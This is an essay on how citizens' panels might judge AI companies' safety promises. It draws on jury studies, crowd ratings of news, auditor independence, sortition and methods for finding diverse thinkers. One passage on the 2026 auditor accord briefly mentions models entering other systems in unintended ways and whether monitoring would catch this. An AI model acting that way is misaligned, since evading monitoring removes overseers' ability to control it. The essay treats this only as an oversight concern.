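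*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, questions whether judging the people who testify will reliably lead a novice to a better-justified belief. This doubt is stronger for AI companies than for Anderson's example of climate science, where a citizen can consult the conclusions of thousands of scientists at separate institutions. Almost everyone who knows the facts about an unreleased AI model may work for the company or depend on it for access. Guerrero, the philosopher who favours choosing legislators by lot, thinks that people often have to rely on experts who may all have biases or interests at odds with theirs. In that case, comparing the experts' interests won't identify one to believe, but it may still help the panel decide which statements to insist on checking.

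### Are AI researchers badly placed to judge?

AI researchers can judge a safety test better than other people, but they may find it harder to judge the company that ran it. Many work for such a company or might want to, and others need a company's cooperation to study its latest model. Researchers in these positions have something to lose by publicly asking who would profit from a weak test. This may be one reason industry experts in Pew's survey trusted AI companies more than academics did.

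Goldman is more concerned about a bias that affects a whole field, because a novice who seeks a second opinion will hear the same bias again. His example is researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. AI safety research could have a milder version of this problem. If its researchers mostly build tests, they may spend more time on whether a test works than on whether a manager will act on a bad result.

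Researchers who personally know a company's safety staff also have information that citizens lack. They may be right to trust the head of the safety team, but they can't infer from her honesty whether the chief executive will listen to her, and their good opinion of her could make them less likely to ask.

More than half of the experts in the Delphi study counted governance failure among their fields, so experts don't overlook institutions in general. Researchers may also know a company's technical track record better than anyone, including which of its past claims about a model turned out to be false. The case for adding lay people is that most of them don't depend on AI companies for work or access, so they have less to lose by asking awkward questions. They may still misinterpret the answers.

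### How juries treat businesses

Civil juries offer the longest record of ordinary people judging the conduct of companies. For *Behind Closed Doors*, Lofquist and Hans (1991) interviewed 269 jurors from 36 cases involving businesses. The interviews suggested that critics were wrong to accuse juries of siding with injured people against firms. Jurors were sceptical of the people who sued, talked more about those people's actions and motives than about the company's responsibilities, and often mentioned the need to limit awards.

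Jurors' general attitudes would have suggested a different result. In a survey of 1,282 people eligible for jury service, reported in the ABA Journal, 56% said they would tend to favour the individual in a lawsuit against a large corporation, and only 10% said they would tend to favour the corporation. Answers to a general question are evidently a poor guide to what people do after hearing a particular case.

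People hold companies to a higher standard than individuals. In a 1989 experiment by Hans and Ermann, participants read about workers harmed by toxic waste on a site they were clearing. Participants judged the same conduct more reckless if the site belonged to a corporation than if it belonged to one man. According to Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026), MacCoun concluded in 1996 that the responsibilities people assign to corporations may matter more than their wealth, so the higher standard may not come mainly from a wish to make a rich defendant pay. Holding corporations to that standard need not be an error, because a corporation can usually afford to look into a danger that one man would miss.

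*The Dignity of the Civil Jury* (Kalven, 1964) assesses the accuracy of juries by comparing their verdicts in about 4,000 civil cases with how judges said they would have decided the same cases. Judge and jury agreed on who should win in 78% of them. Juries found for the plaintiff in 59% of cases, only slightly more often than judges would have (57%). If both had favoured plaintiffs at these rates but otherwise decided at random, they would have agreed in only 51% of cases. Juries therefore responded to much the same features of a case as judges did.

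Judges may share the jury's mistakes, since both hear the same witnesses. *Doctors & Juries* (Peters, 2007) reviewed studies that compared verdicts with a more independent standard, in which doctors or other reviewers had assessed the quality of the medical care behind malpractice suits. Doctors won 80% to 90% of the jury trials in which the evidence of negligence was weak, about 70% of borderline ones and about 50% of those in which it was strong. So juries could tell better care from worse, even though the subject was technical. They still sided with half of the doctors who faced strong evidence, and their errors favoured doctors more often than patients. That is somewhat reassuring for a government that worries about citizens condemning every company on principle.

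Researchers have found little evidence that demographics matter here. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine et al., 2001), a review of 45 years of research, found that jurors' demographic characteristics had weak and inconsistent effects on verdicts.

Juries have advantages that citizens' assemblies usually lack. Each side has a lawyer who tries to expose weaknesses in the other's story, and a court can make a company hand over its internal documents. A panel that hears a company's presentation and then asks questions for an hour has much less information to judge from. The record of juries is therefore good evidence for lay judgment only when someone has investigated the facts and argued both sides.

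### How crowds rate news sources

Research on news comes closer to the question of whom to trust. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked 1,010 Americans in one study and 970 in another how much they trusted 60 news sites, including mainstream sites, highly partisan sites and sites that published made-up stories. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same sites. When Democrats and Republicans were given equal weight, the public's average ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers'.

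General distrust can't produce that correlation, so the participants were distinguishing between sources. If everyone lowered every rating by two points, the correlation would stay the same, because it depends only on which sites people trust more than others.

In *Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) showed the headlines and opening sentences of 207 individual articles to 1,128 Americans, while three fact-checkers researched each article in full. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another, a modest benchmark of about 0.6 on average. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) reviewed such research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and found strong correlations between crowds and fact-checkers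 across a variety of study designs and groups of participants.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported a less favourable result with fresher news. The researchers collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular stories within three days of publication. The crowds did worse than professional fact-checkers, however the researchers combined the ratings. The crowds did best when the researchers used only people with high political knowledge, which counts against relying on a representative sample. A new promise from an AI company resembles fresh news, because reporters and critics have had little time to examine it.

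Party balance was not the main source of accuracy in these studies. Democrats distinguished more sharply than Republicans between mainstream and unreliable sites, and they agreed more often with fact-checkers about articles. A crowd of Democrats alone would therefore probably have matched the fact-checkers at least as well as a balanced one. Balance may make the ratings more acceptable to Republicans, but that is a gain in legitimacy rather than accuracy. Balance also protects against choosing the less accurate party when nobody knows in advance which one that is. The crowds were balanced by party but not by age, sex or ethnicity, so the studies don't directly support demographic balance.

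What people do before they judge seems to matter more. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments and Reduces Partisan Bias*, had liberals and conservatives judge 374 articles. Some participants first had to search for evidence and link to the best they found. Liberals and conservatives in this group differed less in their judgments, and a panel of 16 or more participants from it predicted another journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did. But Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found in five experiments that searching online made people more likely to believe false articles, partly because some searches led to unreliable sites. An organiser who asks panellists to investigate a company should probably help them find good sources.

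Panellists will depend on other people to find and explain most of the facts. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls such people knowledge intermediaries, and argues that citizens get more trustworthy information when many intermediaries challenge one another than when one authority decides what is true. For a panel on AI, the intermediaries might be journalists, former employees and researchers at rival institutions.

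AI companies are likely to be harder for lay people to rate than news sites. Pennycook and Rand found that crowds were much worse at judging news sites when ratings from people who had never heard of a site were excluded. People distrusted unfamiliar sites, which worked because most of the unreliable ones were obscure. Familiarity doesn't help people compare Google with OpenAI, because both are well known.

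The 60 sites also differed widely in quality. If AI companies differ only a third as much in trustworthiness as the sites did in quality, and the crowd's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.90 would fall to about 0.57. Citizens could therefore be quite good at spotting a fraud but still struggle to rank six well-known firms.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

An accord that the heads of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 shows how the cues work in practice. According to Mascellino, it calls for internal controls on powerful models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. It created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, used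 the same phrase to sum up the accord's terms.

In December, Trump's AI task force set deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

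| Cue | What a citizen could ask | What takes technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Who chooses and pays the auditor? Can the company drop it after a bad report? | Very little |
| Track record | What became of the company's earlier safety promises? What did it change after its last incident? | Whether the change fixed the fault |
| Promises and deeds | Has the company named an auditor by the deadline? When will the audit end? | Whether the audit covers the controls that matter most |
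| Openness to inspection | Which models, records and staff can the auditor see? Who gets the full report? | How much access an auditor needs to find a hidden ability |
| Treatment of critics | Can staff and auditors publish objections without losing a job, shares or a contract? | Whether an objection is correct |

People have good reason to ask who pays an auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy.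 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

The AI companies have agreed to hire their own auditors, an arrangement like the one that failed in Gujarat. A panellist who used to run a small business and paid her own accountant might well spot the problem without knowing what the auditors will test.

To judge the companies' track record, citizens can look back to July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also signed the 2026 accord. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the 2023 commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The 2026 promises add a deadline for hiring an auditor but leave much of the rest open.

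*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on those earlier promises and later ones, using 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on securing their models against theft. The scores rest only on what the companies had published, and the companies had not promised to publish anything about most of the commitments. A zero may therefore mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence.

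OpenAI's high score also seems to conflict with the reports about its safety team's computing power and its departing employees, but both can be accurate because the scores measured what companies disclosed and the reports came from insiders. A citizen who used only one of these sources would be misled, so a panel has reason to look at several cues.

Employees and journalists may be more likely than outside auditors to reveal a problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, journalists 13% and auditors 10%. Those auditors had legal duties and long-established standards, which AI auditors mostly lack. The question about treatment of critics is therefore at least as important as the one about auditors, although the December deadlines concern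 teams, auditors, controls and boards.

Good answers to every question in the middle column would still leave a technical gap, because an auditor who is independent, well paid and free to publish could use a test that misses the danger. The accord asks companies to ensure that models don't enter other systems in unintended ways. Someone has to understand how the model acts and what traces it leaves to know whether a company's monitoring would detect such an intrusion. The panel could ask a specialist with no stake in the company what the audit would fail to detect. It would again be relying on an expert, but on a narrower question and with less reason to suspect the answer.

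### Distrust, staging and shared rules

A citizen who distrusts all big companies may look shrewd without being able to tell which ones deserve trust. If seven out of ten companies will break a safety promise, someone who distrusts all ten is right about seven. A second person who distrusts five of those seven and trusts two of the other three is also right about seven, but only the second person's judgments help a government decide which company needs closer supervision. To measure this skill, researchers have to check whether people trust reliable companies more than unreliable ones, as the news studies did with websites. Surveys of confidence in AI companies can't measure it, because they record only the general level of trust.

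Companies can also produce these cues for show. Once everyone knows that citizens look for an outside auditor, careless companies will hire one too. In an invented example, half of all companies are careful, and 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones hire an auditor. Learning that a company has an auditor then raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to only 51%. A cue is more useful if a careless company has more to lose by giving it than a careful one does. Letting the auditor publish its whole report, including the failures, might be such a cue. If 60% of careful companies and 15% of careless ones would allow it, the probability rises from 50% to 80%. A panel won't have real figures like these, but when a company does something reassuring, the panel can ask whether a company with something to hide would have done the same.

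Even an honest cue adds little if everyone uses the same one. If "follow the money" gives the right verdict about a company 65% of the time, a whole panel that applies it to the same facts will do no better. If five people each used a different cue, all 65% accurate and with unrelated errors, their majority verdict would be right 76% of the time. Real cues overlap, so the actual gain would be smaller. Still, an organiser would do better to make sure that someone is looking at each cue than to add more people who distrust profit. Balancing age and sex does not ensure this, since people in every group think to ask who benefits.

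### Do jobs and money predict these judgments better than demographics?

Financial ties seem to predict how people judge companies better than most demographic categories do, although the comparison is rough and the evidence on employment is less clear. In the cancer research, which covered only 44 papers, the funding source would explain about 16% of the variation in whether a conclusion was unfavourable if each kind of funder had backed the same number of studies. In Pew's surveys, employer type explained more of the variation in experts' confidence in AI companies than gender did in the public's optimism about AI, but less than gender did in the experts' own optimism.

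All of this evidence concerns whether people lean toward trust or distrust, not how often they are right. An AI company's employee may trust it because he owns its shares or because he has watched it delay a release at great cost. A former employee may distrust it because of what she saw or because of how she left. Their ties to the company give both of them better information than a stranger has, but also a reason to misread it. The closest evidence on accuracy is that people with more political knowledge judged news better, which suggests that knowing the subject helps. No one has tested whether people who have worked as auditors, safety inspectors or union representatives are better than others at spotting an AI company that will break its promises.

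The December promises would make such a test fairly easy. Before each deadline, researchers could ask people with different jobs, ages and backgrounds which of the six companies will name an auditor on time, give it full access and publish its findings. Within a year or so, most of the answers would be what Goldman calls exoteric, so anyone could check who had been right.

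## Are there better ways than demographic quotas to find people who think differently?

An organiser who can't tell which jobs, experiences or habits of thought will help a panel could pick its members by lottery. Landemore argues for choosing a national legislature this way. She starts from the idea that, under the Hong-Page theorem's conditions, variety of thinking can matter more than individual skill. More people usually bring more variety, so ideally everyone would take part, but a whole country can't hold one discussion, so a smaller group has to. Elections favour the rich and educated, and the people who run for office may share a temperament. A lottery gives up any gain in average ability that elections might bring, but it reproduces in miniature the ways of thinking found in the population, including those nobody has thought to look for.

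The argument assumes that average citizens are competent enough for the task. Equality by Lot's *Kogelmann* (2026) reports on a paper in which Brian Kogelmann examines the objection that they are not. Landemore cites the citizens' assembly in British Columbia, whose members spent several months in 2004 working out a sophisticated proposal for electoral reform. This example offers some reassurance that a panel could judge a company's promises, but not that it could judge technical tests.

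### Why not give extra seats to unusual thinkers?

A lottery copies the population's variety but doesn't maximise it. Landemore agrees that extra seats for people who think in unusual ways would improve an assembly if we knew what problems it would face. To deal with an economic crisis, for example, she would want economists from rival schools. But legislators serve for years, and nobody can predict which wars, crashes or disasters they will face. Labels such as "Keynesian" are also too crude to capture how people think. And adding seats for one kind of variety can reduce another, since an assembly full of economists and environmentalists may include few people who understand the problems of poor single mothers.

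Landemore (2018), in *What Does It Mean to Take Diversity Seriously?*, again limits the argument to an "all-purpose assembly" whose organisers don't know which differences will matter. A panel on an AI safety plan has a single purpose known in advance, so her case for a pure lottery is weaker there. She mentions an exception to the lottery, a 2001 deliberative event in Australia about the situation of Aboriginal people. Aboriginal people made up less than 3% of the population, so the organisers gave them extra seats to form a critical mass. Those organisers knew both the topic and the relevant minority beforehand, whereas the organisers of an AI panel know the topic but often not the relevant minority.

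### One rare heuristic and 40 seats

Suppose 2% of adults, when shown any safety plan, would ask what would make the company halt a release. A random panel of 40 has a 55% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A 95% chance would require 149 members.

Whether reserved seats help depends on where those 2% are. Take a group that makes up 5% of the population, so that its proportional share is two seats. If everyone with the heuristic belongs to this group, 40% of its members have it. Two reserved seats then give a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of including it, and six give 1 − 0.6⁶ = 95%. If the heuristic is spread evenly across the population, reserved seats change nothing. The table adds two cases in between:

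| How common the heuristic is in the group | Two reserved seats | Six reserved seats |
|---|---|---|
| As common as elsewhere | 55% | 55% |
| Twice as common as elsewhere | 55% | 59% |
| Ten times as common as elsewhere | 56% | 74% |
| Found only in the group | 64% | 95% |

Since identity is only weakly linked to judgment, the top two rows are probably the most realistic for age, sex and region. It's hard to imagine a habit of thought that 40% of one age group have and nobody else does, but easier to imagine one like that among people who have worked as safety inspectors.

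The organiser also has to pick the right group. Suppose the population consists of 20 groups of equal size, and only one of them has the heuristic. The organiser gives six seats to one group and draws the other 34 members at random from the rest. The chance of including the heuristic is 95% if the chosen group has it and 51% if it doesn't. An organiser who picks a group blindly therefore has a 54% chance, slightly worse than a plain lottery, as Landemore's argument would suggest. But reserving seats is better than a lottery if the organiser has more than a 9% chance of picking the right group. Even a modest idea of who might have the heuristic therefore justifies reserving seats, provided the heuristic is concentrated in one group.

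### When variety is rare or stays at home

Kelly (2014), in *Democracy as the rule of a small many*, objects that a lottery produces a varied assembly only if ways of thinking are spread fairly evenly through the population. He imagines a country where every possible way of thinking exists but 99.99% of people share the same one. A random panel of 40 would have a 0.4% chance of including anyone who thinks differently. Kelly thinks large democracies tend towards this uniformity because political parties and media companies spread a few ways of framing each issue and marginalize the others. He concludes that democracies should be small. Handing power to provinces would not help much if the same parties and media dominated all of them.

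Kelly gives no measurements of how evenly ways of thinking are spread, and a panel doesn't need them all to be equally common. It has an 87% chance of including someone with a heuristic that 5% of people have, but only a 4% chance if one person in a thousand has it. His objection could well apply to AI, if most people learn about its dangers from similar news stories. It would then count against demographic quotas too, because people of every age and region would have learned from similar stories. Heuristics that people learn at work should be less affected.

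Organisers also draw their panels only from people who volunteer. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports a median acceptance rate of 4% in an OECD database, though about half the cases had no figure. In a symposium on Landemore's work, introduced by Jane Mansbridge, the political scientist Christopher Achen calls the people who agree to take part "a really bad sample". In assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, well-educated people had more than twice their proportionate share of seats. Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare correct much of this, and that elected parliaments are far less representative.

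Quotas help with characteristics that organisers can see. Lisbon's citizens' assembly had no reserved seats, and its members skewed towards people with white-collar jobs and more formal education, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*. But *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that separate quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee a fair share of young women, and covering every combination of characteristics soon takes too many seats. Spada and Peixoto calculate that a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include every combination of gender and four other characteristics with five categories each.

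Even when the quotas work, panels still differ from the population in less visible ways. In *Reconsidering Diversity*, Talukder and Paulis compared participants in such panels with the general population in Luxembourg, the UK and Poland. Participants were more interested in politics, whatever their social background, and politically engaged people saw the topics under discussion differently. If people with the 2% heuristic are half as likely as others to volunteer, a panel's chance of including one falls from 55% to 33%. If they are twice as likely, it rises to 80%. Self-selection can also help, for instance if people who have had trouble with an AI system are keener to take part.

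Rewording the invitation is a cheap way to attract different people. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports an Austrian experiment that randomly varied the letter inviting 14,999 people to apply for an assembly on handling future crises. The standard letter asked for ideas and solutions, and the participants it recruited believed more strongly than other Austrians that they controlled their own lives. A letter that stressed the value of different personal perspectives attracted more applicants, and the participants it recruited were more representative of Austrians in this belief. The experiment does not show whether these participants also reasoned differently.

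### Selecting on something closer to thought

Landemore's own examples suggest reserving seats by occupation. In her story about the New Haven bridge, a technician and an accountant ruled out proposals that wouldn't work, which pushed the group towards better ones. She also imagines a code-breaking team of a crossword specialist, a mathematician, a poet and a computer scientist. She admits this team isn't random, because she chose its members for traits that seemed relevant to the problem.

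Studies give mixed support for choosing people by occupation. Job-related diversity made little difference on average in company teams, but raters' backgrounds predicted how they judged police traffic stops. Asking volunteers about their present and past jobs takes almost no effort. The method fails if the organiser lists the wrong jobs, or if a job has taught people to overlook the problem. A former auditor, for example, may put too much faith in audits.

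Selecting people by their experience of AI is a more direct way to find those who have seen it fail. The South Korean red-teaming study recruited participants in a similar way. Screening this way takes longer than asking about people's jobs, because organisers have to read or listen to their accounts. It also misses people who don't know that an algorithm handled their application. If someone has a useful fact but no unusual way of thinking, the panel could hear from them as a witness and give the seat to somebody else.

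Organisers could also balance volunteers by their prior attitude to AI. Talukder and Paulis recommend considering political diversity in recruitment, and the 2021 survey of American adults found that a few basic values predicted attitudes to AI much better than demographics alone. Balancing attitudes would probably change what a panel recommends. But two people may distrust AI companies for the same reason, in which case the second adds little to the search for gaps, so this method is best suited to deciding what risk is acceptable. Attitudes are easy to fake, too. Spada and Peixoto warn that people with rare combinations of characteristics are more likely to win a place, so volunteers who know the criteria have a reason to lie.

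There is little evidence that measuring cognitive style works, though it sounds like the most direct approach, and more variety of style is not always better. Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams*, found that teams with moderate diversity of style did better across a range of tasks than teams with very little or a great deal. It's also unclear whether a general test predicts how someone will examine a safety plan, since people who scored as holistic thinkers on one measure often didn't on others. An organiser would have to test every volunteer and explain to the public why someone was denied a seat because of a questionnaire score.

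An organiser can combine these methods with a lottery. Grim and colleagues tested mixed teams of nine in their version of the Hong-Page simulation. When all members searched at the same time, teams with three or four top performers did better than teams with more or fewer, as long as the other members were chosen at random. This suggests that a few well-chosen members can help a group otherwise picked by lottery, though an organiser can't use the simulation to work out how many of 40 seats to reserve for them.

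### Changing how members think

Instead of looking for people who think differently, an organiser can ask the same people to think in different ways. Keck and Tang (2020) tested this in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*. They told some participants to trust their intuition and gave them only a few seconds per question. Others had unlimited time and had to think carefully about their reasons. A third set received no special instructions. Keck and Tang then averaged the estimates of randomly formed crowds. The table shows the average error of the largest crowds, with football forecasts measured against betting odds:

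| Task | Crowd size | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Half analytical, half intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of historical events (years) | 48 | 87.7 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| World Cup football matches (percentage points) | 31 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| Weight of people in photographs (pounds) | 30 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

On the historical dates, a mixed crowd of ten (error 77.1 years) was slightly more accurate than 48 thinkers of any one kind. In crowds of 30 or more, the remaining error comes mainly from shared biases. A mixed crowd's estimate lies about midway between those of the two kinds of thinkers, so it can be better than both only on questions where they err in opposite directions. Demographic groups rarely showed this bracketing.

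This is the strongest evidence for any of the alternatives, because the researchers randomly assigned participants a way of thinking and found the benefit in three different tasks. The method is also easy to try. But the intuitive participants had both different instructions and less time, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two. Keck and Tang also warn that adding intuitive judgments probably won't help where intuition is much less accurate than careful thought, as in formal logic. A panel could use the method for forecasts by collecting quick estimates from half its members and careful ones from the rest, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a technical test can detect a dangerous ability.

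To look for gaps in a plan, the organiser could give each table a different question, such as who loses money if the company keeps a promise. This goes beyond what Keck and Tang tested. Assigning questions guarantees that someone will be asked to use a particular heuristic, but the organiser must already know of it. A lottery can bring in heuristics that nobody expected. People may also pursue an assigned question half-heartedly. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that real disagreement stimulated more and better solutions than disagreement someone had been told to act out.

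### Checking a panel before it talks

An organiser can check for cognitive diversity after choosing the members, but must do so before they start to influence one another in discussion. One way is to compare their reasoning about a short safety plan. Each member reads the plan alone and writes down or dictates what is missing and why it matters. Two people who don't know who wrote what then group the answers by the concern they raise and remove any that make no sense.

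A method published in 1953 by the statistician I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, can estimate how much such a panel has missed. The chance that the next answer raises a new concern is roughly the number of concerns raised only once, divided by the total number of answers. If 40 members give 200 answers, and 20 concerns appear only once, that chance is about 10%. If only four concerns appear once, it is 2%, so more members like the existing ones would add little. Different kinds of people might still raise other concerns, so the organiser should give the same exercise to some outsiders.

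Comparing errors requires questions with known answers, such as how often companies met past safety deadlines. The organiser records how far each member's estimate is above or below the truth, then calculates how strongly these errors are correlated between each pair of members. If the errors vary equally and have an average correlation of *r*, 40 people are worth about

40/(1 + 39*r*)

independent people. Among Keck and Tang's analytical participants, the correlation for historical dates was 0.18, which would make 40 people worth only about five. At 0.07, the figure for intuitive participants, they would be worth about 11. The organiser must also check accuracy, because people who guess wildly can have uncorrelated errors too. And the correlation misses any bias that is the same on every question, such as always estimating 10% too high.

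To compare how members search for information, the organiser can give them a folder containing the plan, incident reports, audit terms and news articles, and record with their consent which documents they open and in what order. For each pair, the organiser divides the number of documents both opened by the number that at least one of them opened. A high average means that members tend to open the same documents. But two people may read the same document for different reasons, so this measure works best alongside their written answers.

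These exercises can also test whether the demographic quotas made the panel's thinking more varied. If pairs from different age groups overlap as much in their concerns, errors and searches as pairs from the same age group, balancing the panel by age probably did not have this effect. In a panel of only 40 members, the organiser could easily miss a small difference but would probably notice a large one.

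Running the written exercise before choosing the panel would be more useful. The Swiss organisers had 177 volunteers for 40 places. They could have drawn most members by lottery, then filled the last few seats with people who raised sensible concerns that nobody already chosen had mentioned. This could favour people who write well, which is a reason to accept spoken answers. Organisers should also keep some of the other volunteers in reserve. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that people often drop out just before a panel meets. One of them may be the only member who would have asked what would make the company halt a release.
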